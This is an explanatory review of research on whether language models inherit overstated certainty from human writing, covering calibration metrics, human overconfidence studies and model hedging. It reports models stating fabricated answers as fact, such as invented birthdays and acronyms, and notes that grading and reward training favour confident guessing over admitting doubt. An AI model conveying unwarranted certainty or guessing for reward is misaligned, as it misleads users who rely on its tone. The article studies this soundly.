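# Do language models inherit human patterns of overstated certainty from their training text?

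## What overstated certainty is and how it is measured in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models, and they tend to state their mistakes in the same assured tone as their correct answers. Researchers call this overconfidence, and they disagree about where it comes from. The models may have learned it from their training text, most of which was written by people, who are also often surer than they should be. It may instead come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and have little to do with how people write.

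In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then among the best openly available models, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Kalai, the paper's first author, was born in the autumn. They asked three times, and the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, and none expressed any doubt.

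Language models often give wrong answers without hedging. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. They found no hedge, such as "I think" or "might", in 75.3% of the wrong answers. Only 2.1% used emphatic words like "definitely". The 75.3% includes answers with mild qualifiers such as "likely", so it somewhat overstates how flat the answers were. Still, the answers sound certain mostly because they lack hedges, rather than because they use emphatic words.

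### Four places to read a model's confidence

The birthday replies are worded with certainty, but whether the model was "certain" in any other sense depends on which of four places one checks.

One is the token probability. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

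p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities and so comes out lower, which is why researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead. For a multiple-choice question, they can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Free text is harder to score because different wordings of the same claim, such as "3 July" and "July 3rd", split the probability between them. The text before the answer also matters a great deal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set under the bare question, and overconfident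 in all 20 under the original prompt. Any report of a model's probability for an answer should therefore include the prompt.

Another way is to ask again and see whether the answer changes. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, draw K further responses to the same question, have a second model judge how many of them contradict the original claim, and set

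confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting responses) / K.

By this measure, the first birthday reply has a confidence of 1 − 2/2 = 0, because both further responses contradict it. Three samples are very few, but they are enough to show that the model gave widely different dates while stating each one as fact.

Another measure is stated confidence, a number the model gives when asked how sure it is. Kim and Kang's prompt, which they took from earlier work, asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0. This works on almost any question, but the number is itself predicted text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that it reflects both whether the model tracks its own uncertainty internally and whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition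 and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a hybrid method that shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the token probabilities of "true" and "false".

The last thing to measure is the wording, which is what ordinary users see. Linguists call words such as "maybe" and "certainly" epistemic markers. A hedge weakens a claim, a booster strengthens it, and a plain statement has neither. Readers usually take a plain statement as certain, so Liu and Cohan count the absence of a hedge as a marker too. It is hard to convert these words into numbers reliably, because people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). Counting hedges can also mislead. When asked what the letters PGGB stand for, ChatGPT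 said they can mean different things depending on context, then offered an invented phrase as one of the most common meanings. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) rightly gives this as an example of a confident falsehood, though a word counter might have scored it as cautious.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which signal was measured.

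### Calibration, overconfidence and a worked example

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A weak model can still be perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 30% confidence and gets 30% of them right. A model is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy on the same questions. For example, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of nine percentage points.

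The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group. Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
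| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.10 |

Then

ECE = (4/10 × 0.20) + (4/10 × 0.25) + (2/10 × 0.10) = 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.20.

Average confidence over the ten answers is 76% and accuracy is 60%, so overconfidence is 0.16. This is lower than the ECE because the model was underconfident in the bottom row. ECE ignores the direction of a gap, so it adds that row's 0.02, while overconfidence subtracts it. A high ECE alone therefore does not show that a model overstates its certainty.

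ECE has two further weaknesses. First, it depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting all ten into a single group lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.16, even though the answers are the same. Second, ECE can be zero even when the model's confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad ones, as it would be if the model had attached 60% to every answer.

For that reason, researchers also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers above form 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Counting ties as half, the right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/24, or about 0.63. The flat 60% policy scores 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC works well for confidence expressed in words because it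 needs only a ranking from doubtful to assertive, not exact numbers. Sadi and colleagues found that their models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so hedging gave some indication of which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.56.

Developers could easily publish calibration results for their models, but they mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

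### How a model is made

Developers build an assistant in stages, and overstated certainty could enter at any of them.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. Developers show the model an enormous body of text and adjust the model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Since a predictor does best under this penalty when its probabilities match the real frequencies, pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. The Allen Institute for AI, which has released all the data for its Olmo 3 models, pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This stage produces a base model, which continues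 documents and answers questions mainly when an answer is the likely continuation.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, developers first collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, using the same kind of objective as before. Next, the model learns from preferences. In the classic version, people choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the assistant's training. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The final step rewards the model when a fixed rule, such as a check of the answer to a math problem, marks its output as correct.

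The training stages are not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and worked-out reasoning into the later part of base training to prepare the model for the next stages. They also used machine-made examples in the imitation stage. A present-day base model is therefore an imperfect stand-in for what a model learns from human writing, and a habit learned from example answers may come directly from another model.

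### Four explanations

With the stages in view, the candidate explanations are easy to place.

- Copied overstatement: people write with more certainty than their knowledge supports, and a model that predicts their text well reproduces the habit. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists imitation of human ways of expressing uncertainty among the possible causes.
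- Borrowed certainty: the writers are honest, but the model takes over their tone without their knowledge. Whoever writes an obituary knows the birthday and states it flatly. From thousands of obituaries a model learns that birthdays come as flat statements, and it may continue in that form for a person whose birthday it never learned. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues supports part of this with a proof that even error-free text leaves a pretrained model producing falsehoods about facts too rare to learn.
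- Rewarded confidence: human raters may prefer assured answers, and the reward model then passes their taste on. Graded tests push the same way. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1 points and candor is worth zero. Steyvers and Peters make a similar remark about people, whose apparent overconfidence can be the best policy given what they stand to gain or lose.
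- Sharpened probabilities: suppose a base model gives one answer 60% and a rival 30%. Preference training may push the favorite to 95% without making the model any better at the question.

Nothing stops all four from operating in the same model, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

The word "inherit" fully applies when a model copies overstatement from its training text, because the writers and the model then have the same fault. Establishing this would require showing that the writers were more certain than their accuracy justified, that the base model repeats this excess certainty, and that changing the text changes the model. Counting confident phrases in the training text does not establish any of this by itself, since the confident statements may all be true.

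In borrowed certainty, the model inherits confident phrasing from its training text, but the fault is the model's, because each sentence was warranted when somebody wrote it. It seems fair to call this inheritance of form, though more cautious writers would not fix it. If the obituary writers hedged more, the model would hedge more too, but its hedges would still follow the writers' doubts rather than the gaps in its own knowledge.

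Rewarded confidence may also have a human origin in the raters' preferences, but those preferences reach the model through judgments of its answers, so this is not inheritance from training text. The example answers used in the imitation stage are a borderline case, because they are text and the model can copy any overstatement in them. Sharpening can happen without any human pattern of overstatement.

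### Telling them apart

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) proposes comparing versions of one model from before and after each training stage to see when excess certainty appears. If it is already present in the base model, that suggests copied overstatement or borrowed certainty, while excess certainty that appears only later suggests rewards, sharpening or the example answers. The comparison works only if the same signal is measured each time. Even then, post-training might bring out a tendency that the base model already had.

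Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed that last difficulty for cognitive biases in general. They took two base models with different biases and swapped the sets of example answers used to finetune them, to see whether the biases would follow the examples or stay with the base model. The biases mostly stayed with the base model, which indicates that they came from it. But two base models can differ in size and design as well as in training text, so this result does not show that the text was the source.

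The point in training at which overconfidence appears cannot separate copied overstatement from borrowed certainty, because both predict an overconfident base model. They differ on which topics should show the excess. Borrowed certainty predicts overconfidence about obscure birthdays but not about the capital of France, which the model knows as well as any writer does. Copied overstatement predicts some overconfidence even on topics where the model knows as much as the writers. A cleaner experiment would train a model on text whose writers hedge exactly as much as their knowledge warrants. The excess should then disappear if overstatement is copied, but remain if certainty is borrowed.

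Rewarded confidence and sharpening both arise in post-training, but the four signals can help distinguish them. Rewards for an assured tone can change the wording and the stated number while repeated samples still disagree as much as before. Sharpening should show up in the token probabilities and make the samples agree, whether or not they are correct. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training when it gave the three different birthdays, so a concentration of probability on a single date cannot explain why its replies sounded certain.

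## Models and people answering the same questions

If language models learned to overstate their certainty from people, it matters how much people overstate theirs. Psychologists have measured this for decades, and their results depend heavily on which questions they ask.

### How overconfident people are

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a two-choice question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then states the probability that the answer is correct, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the early research in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found overconfidence in most tasks. The main exception was weather forecasters, who were well calibrated and had attached probabilities to their forecasts every day for years.

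The reviewers gave general-knowledge questions to psychology graduate students, then sorted both the students and the questions by the results. The weakest students got 85% of the easy questions right and 34% of the hard ones, but their average confidence fell only from 82% to 68%. They were slightly underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident by 34 points on the hard ones, a pattern researchers call the hard-easy effect. People do notice difficulty, but they don't adjust their confidence enough. Across 16 experiments, average confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, yet accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% and confidence only from 65% to 86%.

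Expertise by itself did not improve calibration. When Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology students questions about psychology and general knowledge, the students got 76% of each set right and were no better calibrated on the psychology questions.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "overconfidence." Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five answers right when she got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is accurate. To measure overprecision, researchers ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the true number less than half the time.

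The three kinds of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 quizzes of ten questions each, and paid them under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest estimates the most. On easy quizzes the participants scored 8.86 on average and believed they had scored 8.64. On hard quizzes they scored 0.71 and believed they had scored 1.50. They therefore overestimated their own scores on the hard quizzes, yet wrongly thought they had done worse than others on them.

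Most studies of language models ask the model how sure it is of an answer. This question cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overrating one's chance of being right. In what follows, "overconfidence" therefore means a blend of the two.

### How much of it is noise

The hard-easy effect looks like a flaw in human psychology, but it may not be one. Moore and Healy explain their quiz results without any vanity or wishful thinking. A quiz-taker begins with some expected score, comes out of the quiz with an imperfect gut feeling, and settles somewhere in between:

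believed score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × gut feeling

Here w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the gut feeling is less reliable. Suppose someone expected a 5 and w is 0.2. If the gut feeling is right on average, the believed score is 1.8 when the true score is 1, and 8.2 when the true score is 9. This is a sensible way to handle unreliable information, but it still produces overestimation on hard quizzes and underestimation on easy ones. It does not explain overprecision, which seems to be the most persistent of the three.

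Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that the familiar patterns of miscalibration would appear even if people's private judgments were perfectly calibrated and their only error was random, added when they turned a judgment into a number.

Suppose someone answers 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones. She is 60% sure of each hard answer and 90% sure of each easy one, and both figures match her accuracy. But on a fifth of each set, she reports the other number by mistake. Her reported confidence then averages 66% on the hard questions, where her accuracy is 60%, and 84% on the easy ones, where it is 90%. Of the 100 answers she marked "90%", only 84 are right. She has no bias, and her average confidence over all 200 questions equals her accuracy, but anyone who gave her only the hard questions would conclude that she is overconfident.

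Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe two further problems. The first is that the confidence scale has limits. A participant who is guessing cannot report less than 50%, so any error must be upward, and a participant who is always right can only err downward. The second is that researchers use accuracy both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, by subtracting it from confidence. If participants do badly on a set of questions by chance, the questions will therefore look hard and the participants overconfident. When Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in a review of two-choice studies, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared. They also found that handpicked questions gave different results from representative samples, as one would expect if trick questions create part of the overconfidence.

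Not all psychologists accepted the argument from random error. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) criticized it in the same journal. Regardless of that dispute, any judge with a noisy sense of its own accuracy can show a hard-easy effect, so a language model could show one without inheriting it from human text.

### Two thousand questions for both

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the only model study here that also put its questions to people, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. To avoid questions that models had simply memorized, they took facts from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, and combined them into 10,000 yes-or-no questions using logical rules, such as negating a fact or chaining two facts together. Five models answered the questions, explained their reasoning, and then gave the percentage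 probability that each answer was correct.

To test people, the researchers checked 2,000 of the questions by hand and recruited participants online. Each participant answered ten questions and reported their confidence on a slider. The payment rule rewarded honest reports. For one question, a computer drew a random percentage. If it was below the participant's stated confidence, she won $5 if her answer was right. If it was above, she won $5 with the probability drawn. Suppose someone is 60% sure but claims 90%, and the computer draws 80%. She then has a 60% chance of winning, when an honest report would have given her an 80% chance.

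The main analysis used the 545 people who reported at least 50% confidence on more than half of their questions. Dropping the others raised average human confidence by about 1.5 points, so if anything it made people look more overconfident. The results for the shared 2,000 questions follow, with the excess computed before rounding.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
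| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |

GPT-3.5 was less accurate than a coin toss, so its 60 points of excess confidence may partly reflect a quirk in how it handled this format. The comparison between people and GPT-4o is more informative because they were about equally accurate, yet GPT-4o's excess confidence was more than six times as large.

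Random error could easily explain why people's confidence exceeded their 66% accuracy by 4 points, but it can't explain much of GPT-4o's overconfidence. Even a model that picked its confidence at random from between 50% and 100% would average 75%, which is 7 points above GPT-4o's accuracy. Something other than random error raised GPT-4o's typical confidence to 94%.

People and models were about equally accurate when fully confident. When participants were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, and the trend lines that Sun and colleagues fitted to the full set of questions put GPT-4o at 80% and Llama 3.1 at 83%. Below full confidence, GPT-4o's accuracy fell much faster than people's. People used the whole range, and in nearly 35% of their answers they put their chances at 50:50. They were right on 54% of those, so they were slightly too modest. For GPT-4o, a drop of 10 points in stated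 confidence went with a drop of about 26 points in accuracy. By the fitted line, it was right only about 54% of the time when it claimed 90%, compared with roughly three-quarters of the time for people.

Sun and colleagues read this steep slope as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate themselves the most. They suggest that a model cannot detect what its training data left out. The numbers fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o's stated confidence does track its accuracy to some extent, but on a badly shifted scale. Nearly all its confidence ratings fell in a narrow band near the top, so a small drop in confidence may have signaled a large drop in accuracy, and its "90%" would have meant what a person's "50%" means. A further result supports this explanation. The three most accurate models were right between 76% and 80% of the time when they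 stated more than 90% confidence, and about half the time when they stated less.

People and models were also unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their confidence. This is some evidence against the idea that models learn how sure people are about each question. It isn't strong evidence, because any two people might also differ a lot in what they are unsure about, and the participants were online volunteers, not the people who wrote Wikipedia.

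In a second experiment, people could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more. Overconfidence increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its stated confidence. Models can therefore also make people more overconfident, and those people may write some of the text that later models learn from.

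### Does confidence follow difficulty?

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) set out to repeat Moore and Healy's quiz experiments on language models. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert levels. Their human results come from the 2008 quizzes, which used different questions, so the comparison with people is much looser than in Sun and colleagues' study.

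The models' confidence hardly fell as questions got harder. When asked simply for an answer and a confidence level, Claude 3 Sonnet got 90% of the high-school biology questions right, with a calibration error of 2 points. On expert physics it got 29% right, with a calibration error of 56 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its stated confidence on the physics questions was still around 85%. Xu and colleagues describe Llama and Claude as falling back on a standard level of confidence whatever the question, and conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

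*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the May 2026 study that found 88% stated confidence and 79% accuracy, seems to suggest the opposite. The paper, which Moore co-wrote, reports that models show a hard-easy effect "like people", though it tested eleven models and no human participants. Most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, where average accuracy was 59%, and underconfident on school science questions, which were easy for them. The average excess of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and would have been smaller with more science and fewer puzzles.

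Their most careful test is LifeEval, which they built themselves. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within a stated number of years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. This avoids one of the problems that Juslin and colleagues describe, in which a lucky or unlucky batch of questions distorts the accuracy figure. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, and the real chance was 10%. When it had to be within twenty years, their average confidence was 81%, and the real chance was 92%.

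The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A model that always answers "85%" is overconfident on every set of questions where it scores below 85% and underconfident on every set where it scores above. Flat confidence is therefore the most extreme form of the hard-easy effect, and Xu and colleagues report both halves of that effect. The difference is one of degree, which LifeEval measures with a slope that is 0 if confidence falls in step with the real chances and about 1 if confidence ignores difficulty. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It was 0.996 for Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller sibling of the Claude model that Xu and colleagues tested, which matches the flat confidence they found using different questions.

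Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Xu and colleagues tested three chat models from early 2024, while nearly half of the models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* were reasoning models.

The tasks matter too, probably a good deal. GPT-4o appears in all three studies. Its stated confidence was 94% on the yes-or-no questions of Sun and colleagues, where it was right 68% of the time. On LifeEval its stated confidence averaged only 60%, and its real chances of being right averaged 55%. LifeEval questions are obviously hard, because a guess at a death to within one year is likely to be wrong, and a model can even work out the odds from what it has learned about mortality. It cannot calculate in the same way whether a half-remembered fact about chemistry is correct, and it is on questions like that that confident errors do harm. The good results of reasoning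 models on LifeEval may therefore not carry over to questions of fact.

Measured confidence also depends on how the model is asked. Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o ten questions and asked how many it could answer, without having it answer them. On a sample of 100 hard factual questions, its average confidence was 25%, and it got 36% right when asked for answers separately. When it answered each question and rated the answer in one go, its confidence was 87% and it got 31% right. With the same model and questions, a change of procedure turned gross overconfidence into mild underconfidence. This makes it hard to see how the model could have any single level of overconfidence, inherited or otherwise. The researchers suspect that producing an answer interferes with judging it, but they did not test this.

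The models stated more confidence when asked to play an expert than when asked to play a layman, though their accuracy barely changed. Llama and Claude also stated less confidence when playing a woman than when playing a man. Nothing in the physics questions explains these differences, so they most likely come from what people have written about experts, laymen and women. At least some of the models' stated confidence therefore seems to come from human text.

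### Round numbers near the top of the scale

Xu and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024), for the observation that models asked to state their confidence as a number usually give one between 80% and 100%. People favor round numbers when they state probabilities, and the models of that period seemed to do the same.

Later models still do this, but unevenly. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' stated probabilities were multiples of 5%, and 61% of the reasoning models' were. These averages hide a wide spread:

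| Model | Type | Multiples of 5% | Average confidence | Average real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | chat | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | chat | 100% | 80% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 49% | 64% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 99% | 50% | 54% |
| o3 | reasoning | 70% | 54% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 29% | 57% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 18% | 53% | 54% |

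Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no preference for round numbers. It gave multiples of 5 no more often than expected by chance, which is about a fifth of the time for whole percentages. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded nearly all its answers. Rounding seems to depend on the developer at least as much as on the type of model. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well behave differently.

The table also shows that a model can round its estimates without being overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded almost every number to a multiple of five but was slightly underconfident. The estimates also stopped clustering near the top of the scale when the task made the odds clear, since most of these averages are far from 80%.

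The rounding appears in the confidence that models state, not in their underlying token probabilities. Token probabilities were available for GPT-4o and the two Llama models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and fewer than 1% of them fell on multiples of 5%.

### What a resemblance can show

The hard-easy effect cannot show that models learned overconfidence from people, even if both are overconfident in the same way. Either a noisy sense of one's own accuracy or a fixed default answer alone can produce the effect.

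*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) has the same difficulty. It tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and reports more overconfidence in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python. The evidence is shaky because some of the reported correlations show overestimation rising with performance. The paper leaves open whether people and models share a mechanism, have different mechanisms with similar results, or show a purely statistical effect. A model that borrowed its certainty from expert programmers would be most overconfident in rare languages, but so would a model that gave the same confidence score every time.

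Arbitrary habits are better evidence of copying than habits the task itself could produce. Any imperfect judge will be too confident on hard questions, but nothing about the task makes 85% a better answer than 83%, or makes the same physics answers less reliable when a model plays a layman. If models round as people do, and lower their confidence when they play people whom others take less seriously, imitation is the natural explanation. However, the round numbers might come from example answers in post-training, and counting how often round percentages occur in the training text is a separate task. Copying how people express confidence also doesn't explain why the numbers are too high.

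Inheritance also fails to explain the size of the excess. If GPT-4o had learned its confidence from people like those in Sun and colleagues' experiment, it should have been overconfident by roughly 4 points at that level of accuracy. It was overconfident by 26, and copying those people's bias cannot account for the other 22. Post-training may explain some of the gap, since every model in these comparisons had been through it. Another possible explanation is that the participants don't represent the people who write training text. They had to answer every question, and they earned money for admitting when they were guessing. Outside an experiment, someone who is 50:50 on a question about Roman emperors usually won't write about it. The text that models learn from would then contain much less doubt than people feel, even if every writer were perfectly calibrated.

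## The words deployed models use for certainty and doubt

Most of the confidence figures so far are numbers that researchers asked models to give. Ordinary users rarely ask for a number and instead judge a model's confidence by its wording.

### Few hedges unless someone asks

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted epistemic markers in the answers of nine models publicly available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They asked each model 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, using 49 different prompts for each question, and searched the answers for 76 boosters and 105 hedges. When the prompt contained just the question, only 5% of the answers included a marker. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and explicitly asking the models to state their certainty raised it to 65%.

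When the models used markers, they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Over the 48 prompts that asked for more than a bare answer, 20% of responses contained a booster and 14% a hedge, while others contained an intermediate marker or none. Six of the nine models used significantly more boosters than hedges. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%; guessing would have scored 25%. The markers therefore carried some information, but phrases like "I'm certain" overstated how reliable the answers were. Zhou and colleagues attribute the preference for boosters to post-training, because the base models they tested used more hedges than boosters and a reward model gave hedges lower scores.

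Those models are no longer current, but newer ones also hedge too little. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots a snippet of a news article and asked for its headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Similarly, three-quarters of wrong answers in the 2026 test described earlier had no hedge.

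*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) investigates why the plain statement is the default by examining one small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers gave it puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. If a puzzle rules out two boxes, the object *is* in the third, but if it rules out only one, the object *might* be in either of the others. They then searched the network for features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, that pushed the next word toward "is" or "might".

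A small group of features produced "might" in the model. Suppressing the top twenty cut its success rate from 99% to zero on uncertain puzzles it had been getting right. Suppressing the twenty features most specific to certainty changed nothing. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 errors tested. The model therefore writes "is" by default, and its sentences show no doubt when the uncertainty features are too weak. Nobody has shown that larger models work the same way.

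On the same puzzles, how often Qwen3-4B was wrongly certain varied with the form of its response. When the evidence left the answer open, it was wrongly certain in 14% of cases if it completed a sentence, 27% if it had the option of "I don't know", and 80% if it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The last figure may be inflated because the model had to give a rating without first giving an answer, so a 5 could mean that it was sure the puzzle had no solution. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a model's numerical ratings express the same certainty as its words.

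### Why readers take silence as certainty

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to markers. They asked 25 participants to imagine a trivia game with an AI agent named Marvin. Each participant saw a question about an obscure capital city and only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Few would have known the capitals, so they had to judge almost entirely by the wording. They relied on both boosted openings and plain ones, such as "The answer is…", nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time.

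Ulmer and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers normally cooperate by being truthful and informative, which includes admitting doubt. A listener who hears no doubt can therefore reasonably infer that the speaker has none. This inference fails with a model that hedges in only 5% of its answers, because its reliable answers and its guesses look alike.

In further versions of the game, the researchers tested whether readers could learn to correct for this. Groups of 25 played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether they had chosen well. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. When boosters always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, players chose correctly 97% of the time. Another group saw five boosted wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and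 chose correctly only 86% of the time in the remaining 30, even though the markers were reliable again. A group that saw five needlessly hedged right answers recovered fully, to 98%. The groups were small, all the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers had dropped the weakest fifth of players, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the lasting effect of a few confident errors is harder to dismiss.

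### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model's "fairly certain" need not mean what a person's does in order to be useful. If the model were right 70% of the time whenever it used the phrase, users could learn that and adjust. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions. They gave each marker a value equal to its track record:

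marker confidence = right answers containing the marker / all answers containing the marker

These values worked reasonably well within one set of questions, where values from one batch differed from the accuracy on a fresh batch by 8 points on average. When applied to a different set, they were off by 18 points, slightly worse than the 17-point error the models made when simply asked for a number. Even the order of the markers, from least to most reliable, hardly carried over. The rank correlation between sets averaged 0.21, where 1 would mean the order was always the same.

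A marker's accuracy rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on each question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. A model that used "fairly certain" without regard to whether its answer was likely to be right would produce much the same result. The phrase would accompany right answers 90% of the time on a set where the model got 90% right, and half the time on a set where it got 50% right. Markers were more consistent in the more accurate models, though with only seven models that trend is tentative.

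Liu and Cohan set an easier test by comparing markers with the model's consistency over repeated samples, which a model might track better than its accuracy. They prompted 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use a marker when unsure. With "no hedge" counted as a marker, the order of the markers stayed largely the same across 11 sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for GPT-5 and at least 0.68 for most of the others. When Liu and Cohan removed "no hedge", the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but did not change for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

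Most of these models therefore distinguish hedging from not hedging, but their choice of one hedge over another means little. Newer models did not clearly do better. GPT-5's average confidence for a marker on one set differed from its confidence on another by 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's differed by only 0.12, but its markers all went with nearly the same level of confidence (the spread was about 8% of the average), so a small difference was easy to achieve.

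Tone depends on more than single phrases. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had coders rate the assertiveness of 800 texts and trained a model to predict the ratings. They used it to score the explanations a GPT-4 model gave when judging whether politicians' statements were true. The scores agreed well with readers' impressions but were only weakly related to the GPT-4 model's internal certainty, and the explanations stayed assertive when that certainty was low.

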